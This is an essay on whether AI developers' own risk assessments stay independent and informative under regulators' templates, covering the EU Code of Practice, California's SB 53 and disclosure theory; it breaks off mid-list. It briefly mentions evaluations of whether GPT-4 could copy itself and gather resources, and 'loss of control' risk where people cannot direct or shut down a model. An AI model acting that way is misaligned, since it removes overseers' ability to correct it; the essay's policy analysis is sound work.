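# Developers' own risk assessments under regulators' templates: do they stay independent and informative?

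## What is a developer's own risk assessment, and why would a regulator want one?

Much of what outsiders know about the dangers of advanced AI models comes from the companies that build them. Before a release, staff at a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might act outside its operators' control. They also judge whether their safeguards are good enough, and publish some account of the tests and that judgment. The result is a self-assessment, a risk assessment by the firm that creates the risk.

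Until 2025, developers decided for themselves what their risk assessments contained. Regulators in the European Union and several American states now specify what these assessments must cover, and have supplied something close to a template, which is a list of topics, fields or model wording that they expect a self-assessment to follow. It is an open question whether a document written this way is still the developer's own analysis, and whether anybody learns much from it.

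### The documents

A *safety framework* is a standing policy in which a developer states which severe risks it will look for, how serious a risk would have to be to become unacceptable, and what the company would do then. OpenAI adopted one, the Preparedness Framework, in 2023. Under the first version, OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in several areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, and committed not to release a model that still rated above medium with its safeguards in place. The framework describes how OpenAI intends to judge models but doesn't include the results for any particular model.

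When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a report on the model, called a *system card*. Outside experts had tested the model for dangerous behaviour, and the card showed answers from an early version next to those from the released one. It also included a preliminary finding that GPT-4 could not copy itself and gather resources on its own. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now write a similar document, the Model Report, and send it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

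*Model cards* are older and usually shorter. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019. One of their examples described a program that detects whether the person in a photograph is smiling, and it covered the program's purpose, its data, and how its error rates differed between men and women and between young and old. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) say model cards provide basic information, such as the type of model and the dataset, and report that some experts doubt whether disclosures like these show that a company has managed its risks responsibly. The doubt is reasonable, because a model card can be accurate and complete and still contain no judgement about danger.

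A document's title is a poor guide to what kind of document it is. METR (2025), a research non-profit that tests advanced models, counts Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* as a company safety policy, and many system cards include everything a model card would.

### Why ask the firm?

A firm that assesses its own product has an interest in a favorable result. Regulators still ask for such assessments, and they did so in other industries before AI. Insurance supervisors, for instance, require a yearly Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) from insurers.

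*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave the approach its name and much of its theory. It sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government steps in. A technology-based rule prescribes a technique, such as a particular chimney filter. A performance-based rule prescribes a result, such as a limit on the chimney's emissions, and lets the firm choose the means. Management-based regulation applies earlier, when the firm is still planning. The firm must study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and (usually) keep records of how the plan is going.

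Officials can sensibly prescribe a technique when firms resemble one another and their methods change slowly. They can prescribe a result when they can measure it easily. Both of these older approaches do badly when firms are varied and results are hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer find the case for making firms plan strongest under those conditions, since a firm knows far more about its own operation than any inspector will.

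Food safety is their clearest example. American meat inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which don't detect bacteria, and perishable meat may have to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive. Plants also differ from one another; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once remarked that no two juice processors use the same ingredients, technique and facilities. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to follow a set of prescribed steps called Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Each plant lists what could go wrong at each stage after food comes in and picks the points at which it can control those hazards. It sets its own limit for each point, checks that it is keeping to the limit, and records what it did when it failed.

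Chemical safety, another of their cases, is a closer match for severe AI risk. The events regulators want to prevent are rare, no laboratory test exists for the safe handling of chemicals, and counting explosions is not an acceptable way to measure performance.

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI fits the same conditions. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model can still discriminate through postal codes that correlate with race. Measuring results is easier for narrow products. Regulators can test an AI-assisted brake the same way they test any other brake, but they have no equivalent test for a general-purpose model, because people put it to too many uses, and both the models and the uses keep changing.

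California's lawmakers had a further reason. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, which she wrote for the Carnegie Endowment with a group under Scott Singer, describes a dilemma: a government that acts early may entrench bad policy, and one that waits may leave people exposed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is an attempt to get out of it by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get powers to verify what the companies claim. (The Carnegie account is a sympathetic one. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state working group that proposed "trust but verify".)

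A self-assessment may have two purposes, which do not always go together. One is to make the firm think, which can work even if no outsider reads the result. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but it keeps the plans confidential and does not oblige anyone to carry them out. Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The other purpose is to inform people outside the firm, which requires the text itself to be informative. SB 53 depends heavily on this second purpose. If the companies' documents contain no useful information, the state gets little of the evidence it passed the law to obtain.

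The first purpose can fail because a firm may prefer not to look. Coglianese and Lazer show this in a small model. Planning costs the firm *C*<sub>p</sub>, and carrying out the plan brings it a payoff *M*, which may be negative. The firm learns *M* only after it has planned, so it must decide whether to plan using the expected payoff, *E*(*M*). Left alone, it will plan if *E*(*M*) is greater than *C*<sub>p</sub>, and will carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. In their example, a study has a 10% chance of uncovering a saving of $1 million, so *E*(*M*) is $100,000, and the firm will do the study if it costs less than that. If the study also has a 10% chance of uncovering a hazard that the regulator will force the firm to fix at a cost of $2 million, with all the benefit going to the public, *E*(*M*) drops to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not doing the study.

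The usual remedy is to penalise firms that fail to plan as well as firms that fail to act. But officials must then be able to tell a serious plan from a token one. They asked the firm for a plan because they knew too little themselves, and that also makes it hard for them to judge the plan.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

AI developers began publishing safety policies well before any law required them to. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six companies did so ahead of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. There was also an official list of topics for such policies almost from the beginning. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, prepared for the same summit, covered nine practices, beginning with "responsible capability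 scaling", under which a company sets its risk thresholds in advance. The government said that nobody was required to adopt these practices.

The next step came in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, among them Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, has the signatories promise to

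- assess the risks of their most advanced models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose them;
- describe how they will keep risks within the thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot;
- assign responsibility and resources for this inside the company;
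- be open about how they carry it out, except where openness would add to the risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

This left nearly every important decision to the companies. They chose the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could define them by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or in some other way, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed one. They were also to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in the assessment. The text doesn't mention any penalties or inspectors.

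More companies wrote policies after it, possibly because of it. METR compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024. By March 2025 it had nine more to examine, from a varied group of firms that included Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI, though xAI's was still a draft.

Few people at the Seoul summit thought promises would be enough. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for domestic regulation. Governments at the summit also planned to develop proposals on shared risk thresholds for discussion before the French meeting. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic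 and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts that by the time of that meeting international gatherings were turning towards investment and adoption. The work of turning promises into legal duties fell largely to legislators and the European Commission.

The EU enacted its AI Act in 2024 and followed it in 2025 with a Code of Practice that has a chapter on safety and security. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The experts reported in June 2025, and three weeks later the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, expanded a less strict successor, SB 53. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes its requirements as codifying what the leading developers had already agreed to do.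 Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, Illinois has since approved a similar bill, and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed their own. The states acted despite opposition from the federal government, which regards many state AI laws as obstacles to innovation.

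CSIS compared nine texts, including the state bills, the European Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Four duties appear in all nine: have a safety framework, assess the risks, mitigate them, and publish the framework, with redactions where necessary. CSIS also found that the most demanding bills failed, while those closest to existing industry practice became law. Much of what regulators now require therefore comes from what companies had already chosen to write. That probably made it possible to pass the laws. It may also mean that an early industry idea of what a risk assessment contains became the official one before anyone knew whether it was a good idea.

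### What a template can fix, and what it can spoil

A developer that writes without a template can leave out whatever is awkward. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the hazards only an expert insider would spot are often the ones the insider can most easily conceal. Free-form documents are also hard to compare. Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, hoped at Seoul that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, and that is difficult when each company picks its own headings. Food inspection had a similar problem. In 2002, Congress's auditors found that USDA staff were not consistently recording repeat violations at meat plants, partly because the department had no uniform criteria for what counted as one.

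More detailed requirements would help with both problems, but they would also make it easier for firms to fill in a template without thinking about their own risks. The Massachusetts law requires a toxics plan to contain a "comprehensive economic and technical evaluation" of the options, and mostly leaves the method to the firm. The federal rule on chemical accidents, by contrast, has eight headings for operating procedures, from initial startup to equipment inspections. An inspector can check these in an afternoon, but a manager can also fill them all in without considering whether the plant needs another. Coglianese and Crum expect the same problem in AI if nobody audits the results, with companies producing the required analyses purely as a formality.

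The early record from meat plants gives some support to both sides. When the USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses. So a prescribed procedure did not stop firms from leaving things out. Yet after the rules came in, salmonella in the meat the department sampled fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product. Both findings are weak evidence, because the 47 plants were under 1% of the total and, as Coglianese and Lazer warn, the salmonella figures compare before and after without controlling for other causes. Together they suggest that a regime can do some good even when it produces poor paperwork, but that is less reassuring where the paperwork is the main thing the public gets.

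Some regulators put general duties in the binding rule and the detail in optional guidance. The FDA did this for seafood. A processor may depart from the agency's guide if it shows scientifically that its own method is as safe. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may come to treat such guidance as binding and stop using the freedom the law gives them, because copying the guide is cheaper and less risky for a firm than defending an alternative.

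## When is a self-assessment independent, and when does it tell a reader anything?

A seafood processor that copies the FDA's guide gives up some independence. Copying doesn't make its plan more biased in its own favour, and if the guide is good, the fish may be safer. An assessment can be independent of the answer the regulator expects, of the firm's commercial interest, or of the mistakes other firms make. A template can increase one kind of independence while reducing another.

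### Independent of what?

An assessment is independent of the regulator if staff would have reached the same conclusion even if the regulator had hoped for a different one. The usual sign that an assessment is not independent is that it covers only the hazards listed in the template, in the same order. If a model shows an odd new ability that the form has no field for, staff who write for the regulator may leave it out without meaning to hide it.

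A self-assessment is independent of commercial interest if its conclusion would have been the same with the launch a year away, or with a competitor's model. Every self-assessment starts at a disadvantage on this test because the developer has a commercial interest in the result.

Independence from other firms' errors is harder to see, because a reader can't judge it from a single report. When five developers all conclude that their models are safe, their agreement is weak evidence of safety if the same mistake could have misled them all.

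Suppose a regulator makes every developer run the same written quiz on dangerous viruses and publish the score. A developer can no longer skip the quiz when it expects a bad result, or substitute an easier one, so commercial interest has less influence on what it reports. But if the real danger is that a model can explain what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph, the quiz will miss it, and every developer's report will have the same gap. Developers will also learn which score satisfies the regulator, and will have little reason to investigate further once they reach it.

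Without the rule, methods would vary more, and each developer could choose the ones that make it look good. A regulator could also let developers choose their tests but require them to list every test they ran, with its result. That limits selective reporting and reduces variety less than the rule does, but developers could still run only the tests they expect to do well on.

### How much shared errors cost

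The damage from a shared blind spot is easy to underestimate because it may not show up in any one firm's record. If five firms each miss a certain hazard 30% of the time and their errors are independent, all five miss it in 0.24% of cases (0.3<sup>5</sup>), or about once in 400.

The five firms now adopt a common template. In 20% of cases, the hazard falls outside the template and all five miss it. In the other 80%, each firm misses it independently 12.5% of the time. Each firm's overall miss rate is still 30% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so an inspector who followed one firm for years would notice no change. But all five now miss the hazard about 20% of the time, some 80 times as often as before.

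A good template should also make each firm better at finding hazards. Suppose it cuts each firm's miss rate to 10%, with half of those misses shared. All five firms then miss the hazard about 5% of the time, which is still about 20 times as often as five independent firms with a 30% miss rate would. Which arrangement is better depends on what happens after a firm finds the hazard. If each firm's mistakes hurt only its own users, the template is much better, because firms make a third as many mistakes. If one firm's discovery can warn all the others, variety matters more. AI seems closer to the second situation wherever models share the same weaknesses, provided that developers publish what they find.

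The figure of 0.24% makes the world without templates look better than it would be. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read one another's papers. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in a highly structured field tend to grow alike as each tries to deal rationally with uncertainty. Developers would therefore share some errors even without a regulator's template, and the template is responsible only for the shared error it adds.

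### What makes a report informative

A report can be independent in all these ways and still be useless, for instance if honest staff had no good way to test for the hazard. A report is *informative* if a different risk would have led to a different report.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

*P*(high risk | report) = *P*(report | high risk) × *P*(high risk) ÷ *P*(report)

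Suppose that 10% of models are high-risk, and that developers write "risk acceptable" for 95% of low-risk models and 90% of high-risk ones. Out of 1,000 models, they would write it for 855 of the 900 low-risk ones and 90 of the 100 high-risk ones. Of those 945 models, about 9.5% are high-risk, so a reader who sees the phrase lowers her estimate that a model is high-risk only from 10% to 9.5% and learns almost nothing.

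If developers instead write the phrase about only 20% of high-risk models, it covers 855 low-risk models and 20 high-risk ones, and her estimate falls to about 2.3%. The bad verdict also becomes more useful, because when a developer declines to call the risk acceptable, the chance that it is high is 64%, compared with 18% under the laxer practice.

Developers treat low-risk models identically in the two cases. The cases differ only in what developers write about dangerous models, so readers can't judge a reporting regime from its reports on safe ones. Accuracy isn't enough to judge it by either, since over 90% of the "acceptable" verdicts are correct even under the laxer practice, because most models are low-risk.

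Boilerplate tells a reader little or nothing, because developers use it about equally often whatever the risk. If they used it exactly equally often, it would be what Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls neutral news. Milgrom shows that neutral news leaves every reader's estimate of the risk unchanged, whatever that estimate was.

In practice the reader doesn't know whether the figure for dangerous models is 90% or 20%. She can check how often a developer has reached an unfavourable conclusion, but a developer that never has may be lax or may have built only safe models. So she has to ask what reasons the developer had to tell the truth.

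### Would a developer volunteer bad news?

The economics of disclosure starts from the hopeful result that a seller who cannot lie will tell buyers everything, even if the product is bad and no law requires him to. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. He may say nothing or make a true statement such as "at least six". If he had seven apples, he would have said "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers take "at least six" to mean six and silence to mean that the box is empty. Economists call this unravelling. When the sellers with the best boxes speak up, buyers expect less from those who stay silent, so the sellers with the next-best boxes have a reason to speak too, and so on down.

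Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product, and he also gives the example of a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. If the result held for AI developers, regulators would hardly need templates, because readers would assume the worst about any hazard missing from a report, so developers would leave nothing out.

The result requires that buyers can check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's statement that "the risk is acceptable" is much closer to the doctor's claim. A score on a public test of a released model is closer to the diamond's weight, since outsiders can rerun the test. But they cannot rerun tests on a version the company never released, or inspect the company's computer security,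 unless the company gives them access.

Grossman's partial remedy for qualities that nobody can check is a warranty on something people can observe. A buyer can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car but can see whether it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown takes the place of a statement about quality. A developer could similarly promise to pay anyone who gets past its safeguards. But a warranty doesn't help with a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company couldn't pay for all of it.

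The pressure to disclose also depends on silence harming the developer. Grossman's seller loses money as soon as buyers assume the worst. But the people who worry most about AI risk reports are often not customers, and customers may want the capabilities that worry other people. A firm that wants its software tested, for example, would welcome a high score on a test of hacking skill, even though the same score would worry a regulator. Unless a regulator, an insurer or a large buyer acts on a developer's silence, the developer can tolerate the suspicion it causes.

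Publishing a result may reveal something useful to competitors. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which disclosure has a fixed cost and firms disclose only results above some threshold, which rises with the cost. For example, suppose that safety scores run from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and that publishing harms a firm as much as losing 10 points in readers' estimate of its score. Firms then publish only scores above 20. Readers know this, so they assume that a silent firm scores 10 on average. A firm with a score of 20 gains nothing by publishing, because the harm would also leave it with the equivalent of 10. Doubling the cost would raise the threshold to 40.

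AI developers have a real reason to withhold details of a biological test, which might help an attacker as well as a competitor. The Seoul commitments let companies hold back information on both grounds, but a developer with an embarrassing result can use the same excuse. Richardson also reports Verrecchia's later finding that firms disclose more when their information is more precise, because withholding it then harms them more. Developers may therefore learn less from vague tests and also find it easier to say nothing about the results.

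**Ignorance.** Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would be no use to a competitor. One of his answers is that outsiders can't tell whether the manager has any information. Suppose the scores are the same, publishing is free, and a quarter of firms have no score because they never ran the test. Firms that scored below 33 will stay silent because readers can't tell them from untested firms. Half of the silent firms are untested and would average 50 if tested, while the other half scored badly and average about 17. Readers therefore estimate the group's average at 33, so a firm that scored lower gains nothing by publishing.

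This seems to fit AI closely, where a developer may not know what its model can do. A developer can write "We found no evidence of dangerous capability" after two months of searching or after two afternoons. Milgrom assumes in his proof that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he left the case where the buyer can't for later work.

A long report may also contain more than a reader can take in. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's observations, the salesman will show him the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer therefore assumes that the rest are no better than the worst he saw. This gives him some protection, but a reader who gets five results out of twenty still knows much less than the developer does.

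A developer that must report everything can still choose which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion*, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and must by law report his whole investigation to a judge, but who decides how to investigate. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead chooses one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, sees that an incriminated defendant is guilty half the time, and convicts all 60. The judge is then right in 70 cases, the same number as if he had acquitted everybody without an investigation, even though the prosecutor didn't lie or hide anything. A developer that designs its own tests has the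 same opportunity, and can take it without intending to mislead, because people tend to stop improving a test once it gives the answer they hoped for.

### Judgements that nobody can check

The central sentence of most risk assessments is a judgement, and a reader usually has no means of proving it false. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied this case, in which an informed party can send any message it likes and the listener acts on it. They found that the sender will at best reveal a range in which the truth lies, and that the message becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in one of the proofs and repaired it. The theorem survived.)

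In a simple model, risk lies anywhere from 0 to 100. The regulator wants restrictions exactly as strong as the risk, while the developer always wants them 10 points weaker. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50, so the regulator can't believe them. The most detailed report the regulator can believe has two grades, "low" for anything under 70 and "high" for the rest. The regulator responds to "low" with restrictions of 35 and to "high" with 85. A developer whose risk is exactly 70 would like restrictions of 60, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport. If the two sides differ by only 5 points, the regulator can believe a report with three grades. If they differ by 25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from the report.

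A reader learns little from a grade of "low", which covers everything from 0 to 70, while "high" narrows the risk considerably. A developer's statement against its own interest deserves more weight than a reassuring one, and a reader can judge this without knowing anything about the model.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into two approaches: in one, people can withhold information but not lie, and in the other, they can say anything. An AI risk report contains both kinds of statement. Readers can check the test scores at least partly, but they mostly can't check the step from the scores to "acceptable". A regulator can design a form that asks for more checkable statements: the threshold, the date on which the developer set it, and the result. The form can't make the developer's interests match the public's.

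### When the document and the work come apart

All these models assume that the firm knows what it is doing and then decides what to say about it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave sociologists reason to doubt even that. They argued that organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures partly because society expects responsible organisations to have them. Adopting them brings legitimacy and protects against charges of negligence, whether or not they help with the work.

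An organisation that strictly enforced its official procedures would keep running into cases that such general rules don't fit, and would create a public record of its own failures. So managers let practice drift away from procedure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The formal structure stays in place, staff do what seems practical, and the organisation tends to drop measurements that might expose the difference. They give the examples of hospitals that ignore information on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. They also expect organisations in the same industry to look similar on paper while their practices vary widely.

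A company with a safety framework could easily have thresholds, a risk committee and a responsible officer, and still decide on launches in a conversation between three executives. This need not involve lying. Meyer and Rowan stress that people in such organisations often act in good faith, and that committed staff work informally to make things come out right. The company's practice might even be better than what the document describes, but a reader would learn little about it from the document. Outsiders often help to keep the practice hidden, because inspectors too can find it easier to assume that the procedures work.

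Meyer and Rowan illustrated their argument with examples but did not measure how often decoupling happens. They thought it most likely where output is hard to evaluate, as in research and development units. They noted that carmakers have less freedom to decouple because customers and governments can inspect each car. AI developers are somewhere in between, because millions of people can try a released model but very few can see how well the company guards it or what the model does inside the company.

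Michael Power's 1997 book, *The Audit Society*, extended the worry to the people who do the checking. He described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from medical audits to teaching audits, and his subtitle called them rituals of verification. An organisation that expects an audit has a reason to produce what auditors can check, such as signed forms and minutes, whether or not these have much to do with the quality of the work. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, acknowledges that his evidence was open to attack and lists the critics' complaints that he concentrated on Britain, picked cases where the effect was already visible, and had no theory of the mechanism behind it. He had already softened his conclusion in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019), where his model allows that auditing may add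 value.

People who favour standard forms can draw a good reply from the disclosure models. Milgrom's salesman discloses everything only if the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. A reader can't tell that a hazard has been left out of a free-form report, but can see an empty field on a form. A regulator can also use the form to ask whether the developer tested for a hazard. In the example with the untested firms, that question would separate them from the firms with bad scores, which could no longer pass as untested by staying silent. The form should also require the test, because a developer that fears the result may otherwise choose not to run it.

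Required fields might make developers volunteer less elsewhere, but this isn't inevitable. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, modelled managers who decide what to tell investors, and found that public information can lead them to disclose more. A developer's readers are not stock traders, so this result shows only that we need evidence before assuming that required fields reduce voluntary disclosure. The stronger objection to forms is that an empty field reveals only omissions that the form's designers thought of, and that a developer can fill the field with boilerplate.

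### Tests to put to a report

A self-assessment is informative when it could have come out differently and someone who was there could contradict it. A developer could write "After rigorous testing, we judge the biological risk to be acceptable" about any model. This invented statement is more informative: "Before we added safeguards, four biologists spent 60 hours with the model and got usable help on 3 of 40 tasks. We had decided beforehand to delay the release if they got usable help on 10 or more." Ten may be a poor threshold, but stating it lets readers argue about it.

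Some questions will separate most sentences of one sort from the other:

- Would the sentence still be true with a competitor's model in it? If so, it is probably boilerplate.
- What result would have changed the conclusion, and did the developer say so before it ran the test?
- Who chose the tests, how many did they run, and how hard did they try? A good report distinguishes hazards that the developer looked for and didn't find from hazards it never looked for.
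- Who could catch a false statement? It may be anyone with an internet connection, an inspector with access to the company's records, or only the employees who wrote the report.
- Did the assessment change anything, such as a launch date or a safeguard? Insurance supervisors ask something similar when they apply a use test, which checks whether a firm relies on its assessment in its own decisions. An assessment that staff finished after the launch can't have influenced the launch.
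- Does the report raise any danger that the template didn't ask about? It helps to read several developers' reports together here. If they all used the same test and all found nothing, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

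## What do the European and American rules fix, and what do they leave to the developer?

European rules already cover several of those questions. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice must tell the AI Office what would overturn its conclusion that a model is safe enough, and must give the office every relevant test result. American laws require less, but more of what they require is public. In both places the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

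### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale harms that these models' unusual capabilities make possible. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. It contains little on how to carry out the assessment, so independent experts (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code sets out ten commitments on safety and security that developers can adopt to show that they comply with the Act.

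Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

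A developer that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance in some other way. Officials suggest in the European Commission's *General FAQ* that the developer provide a "gap analysis" comparing its measures with the Code's, and warn that the developer may face more requests for information. A company that rejects the Code may therefore still have to describe itself in the Code's terms. Coglianese and Lazer had a similar worry about the FDA's optional guidance.

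A signatory begins by writing a safety framework. It has to look for systemic risks under five broad headings, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and it must always assess four in particular:

- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that the model makes possible or easier;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
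- harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

For each of the four risks, the developer defines tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. In its framework, the developer also describes the safeguards each tier would require and forecasts when it will have a model in a higher tier. Before release, it decides whether each risk, and the total risk, is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. If not, it must reduce the risk and repeat the assessment before releasing the model.

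The developer supplies most of the substance. Samwald and colleagues don't fix the number of tiers, the boundaries between them, or the size of the margin. One developer may estimate a risk as "moderate" while another gives ranges for its probability and for the damage in euros, and both formats satisfy the Code.

Searching for risks under five headings gives developers a reason to look beyond the four named risks. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

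### What goes into a Model Report

Before it puts a model on the market, the developer writes the Model Report. Among other things, the report must contain:

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail;
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities;
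- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators;
- a general description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The duty to report all relevant results limits selective reporting, but the developer still chooses the tests and decides which results are relevant. The Code also requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out dangerous capabilities as the attackers they have in mind, and it gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. A finding of "no evidence of dangerous capability" is more informative after a search like that than after a brief one.

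Random samples prevent the developer from showing only the runs that look best, but five samples can easily miss rare behavior. If a model does something alarming in 10% of runs, five samples will include it at least once about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). If it does so in 1% of runs, the chance is about 5%. The developer must add any individual run that matters for understanding a risk, but it decides which runs those are. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but will probably do so mainly when it already suspects a problem.

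The duties are lighter for a model that the developer judges "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have gone through the full process, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmark tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer also must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would make it materially more dangerous. If all this holds, the developer needs no outside evaluators and doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. It must still justify the comparison in a Model Report to the AI Office.

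This saves work on minor updates. It also lets a developer use a model that nobody assessed under the Code as the standard of safety, if that model was on sale early enough and the developer has no reason to think it unacceptable. The Code isn't entirely clear on whether a model released through the lighter route can become the reference for the next one. If it can, a developer could release a series of slightly more capable models without an outside evaluation of any of them.

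### The one real form, and who reads what

The Code does include an ordinary form, the Model Documentation Form, but developers don't have to judge how dangerous a model is to fill it in. The form covers a separate duty under the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to document certain facts for regulators and for companies that build products on their models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the form's categories, which include the model's licence, size, architecture, intended uses and training data, and the energy and computing power used to train it.

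The developer must complete the form before release, keep it up to date and store it for at least ten years. The AI Office can request it, and companies building on the model should normally get the parts they need within 14 days. Signatories don't have to make it public, although the Code encourages them to. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

The AI Office does not appear to have issued a form for Model Reports. The European Commission's page about the Code offers the Model Documentation Form for download, but nothing similar for the longer Model Report. The Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) came with a separate document on submitting papers about models with systemic risk. A developer can use the Code's list of required contents as headings, which would make a Model Report look like a completed form.

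The AI Office is willing to write stricter templates. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a draft template for organisations that must assess how their use of certain high-risk AI systems affects people's fundamental rights. Once the Commission finishes it, those organisations will have to use it, and it will become an automated online tool. The AI Act requires the AI Office to produce this template, but does not require one for Model Reports.

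Much of what the Code requires never reaches the public. Developers must send the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five working days of approving it internally. They must send the Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, with redactions only where national security law demands them. The AI Office may accept the full report up to 15 working days late if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version on time. Developers publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't tell how frank a Model Report is from what the company publishes.

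### The American laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes how they approach ten topics:

- using national and international standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities;
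- applying safeguards;
- reviewing both before a release or extensive internal use;
- using third parties to assess risks;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased models from theft or tampering;
- responding to safety incidents;
- governing all this inside the company;
- managing the risks of the company's own use of its models.

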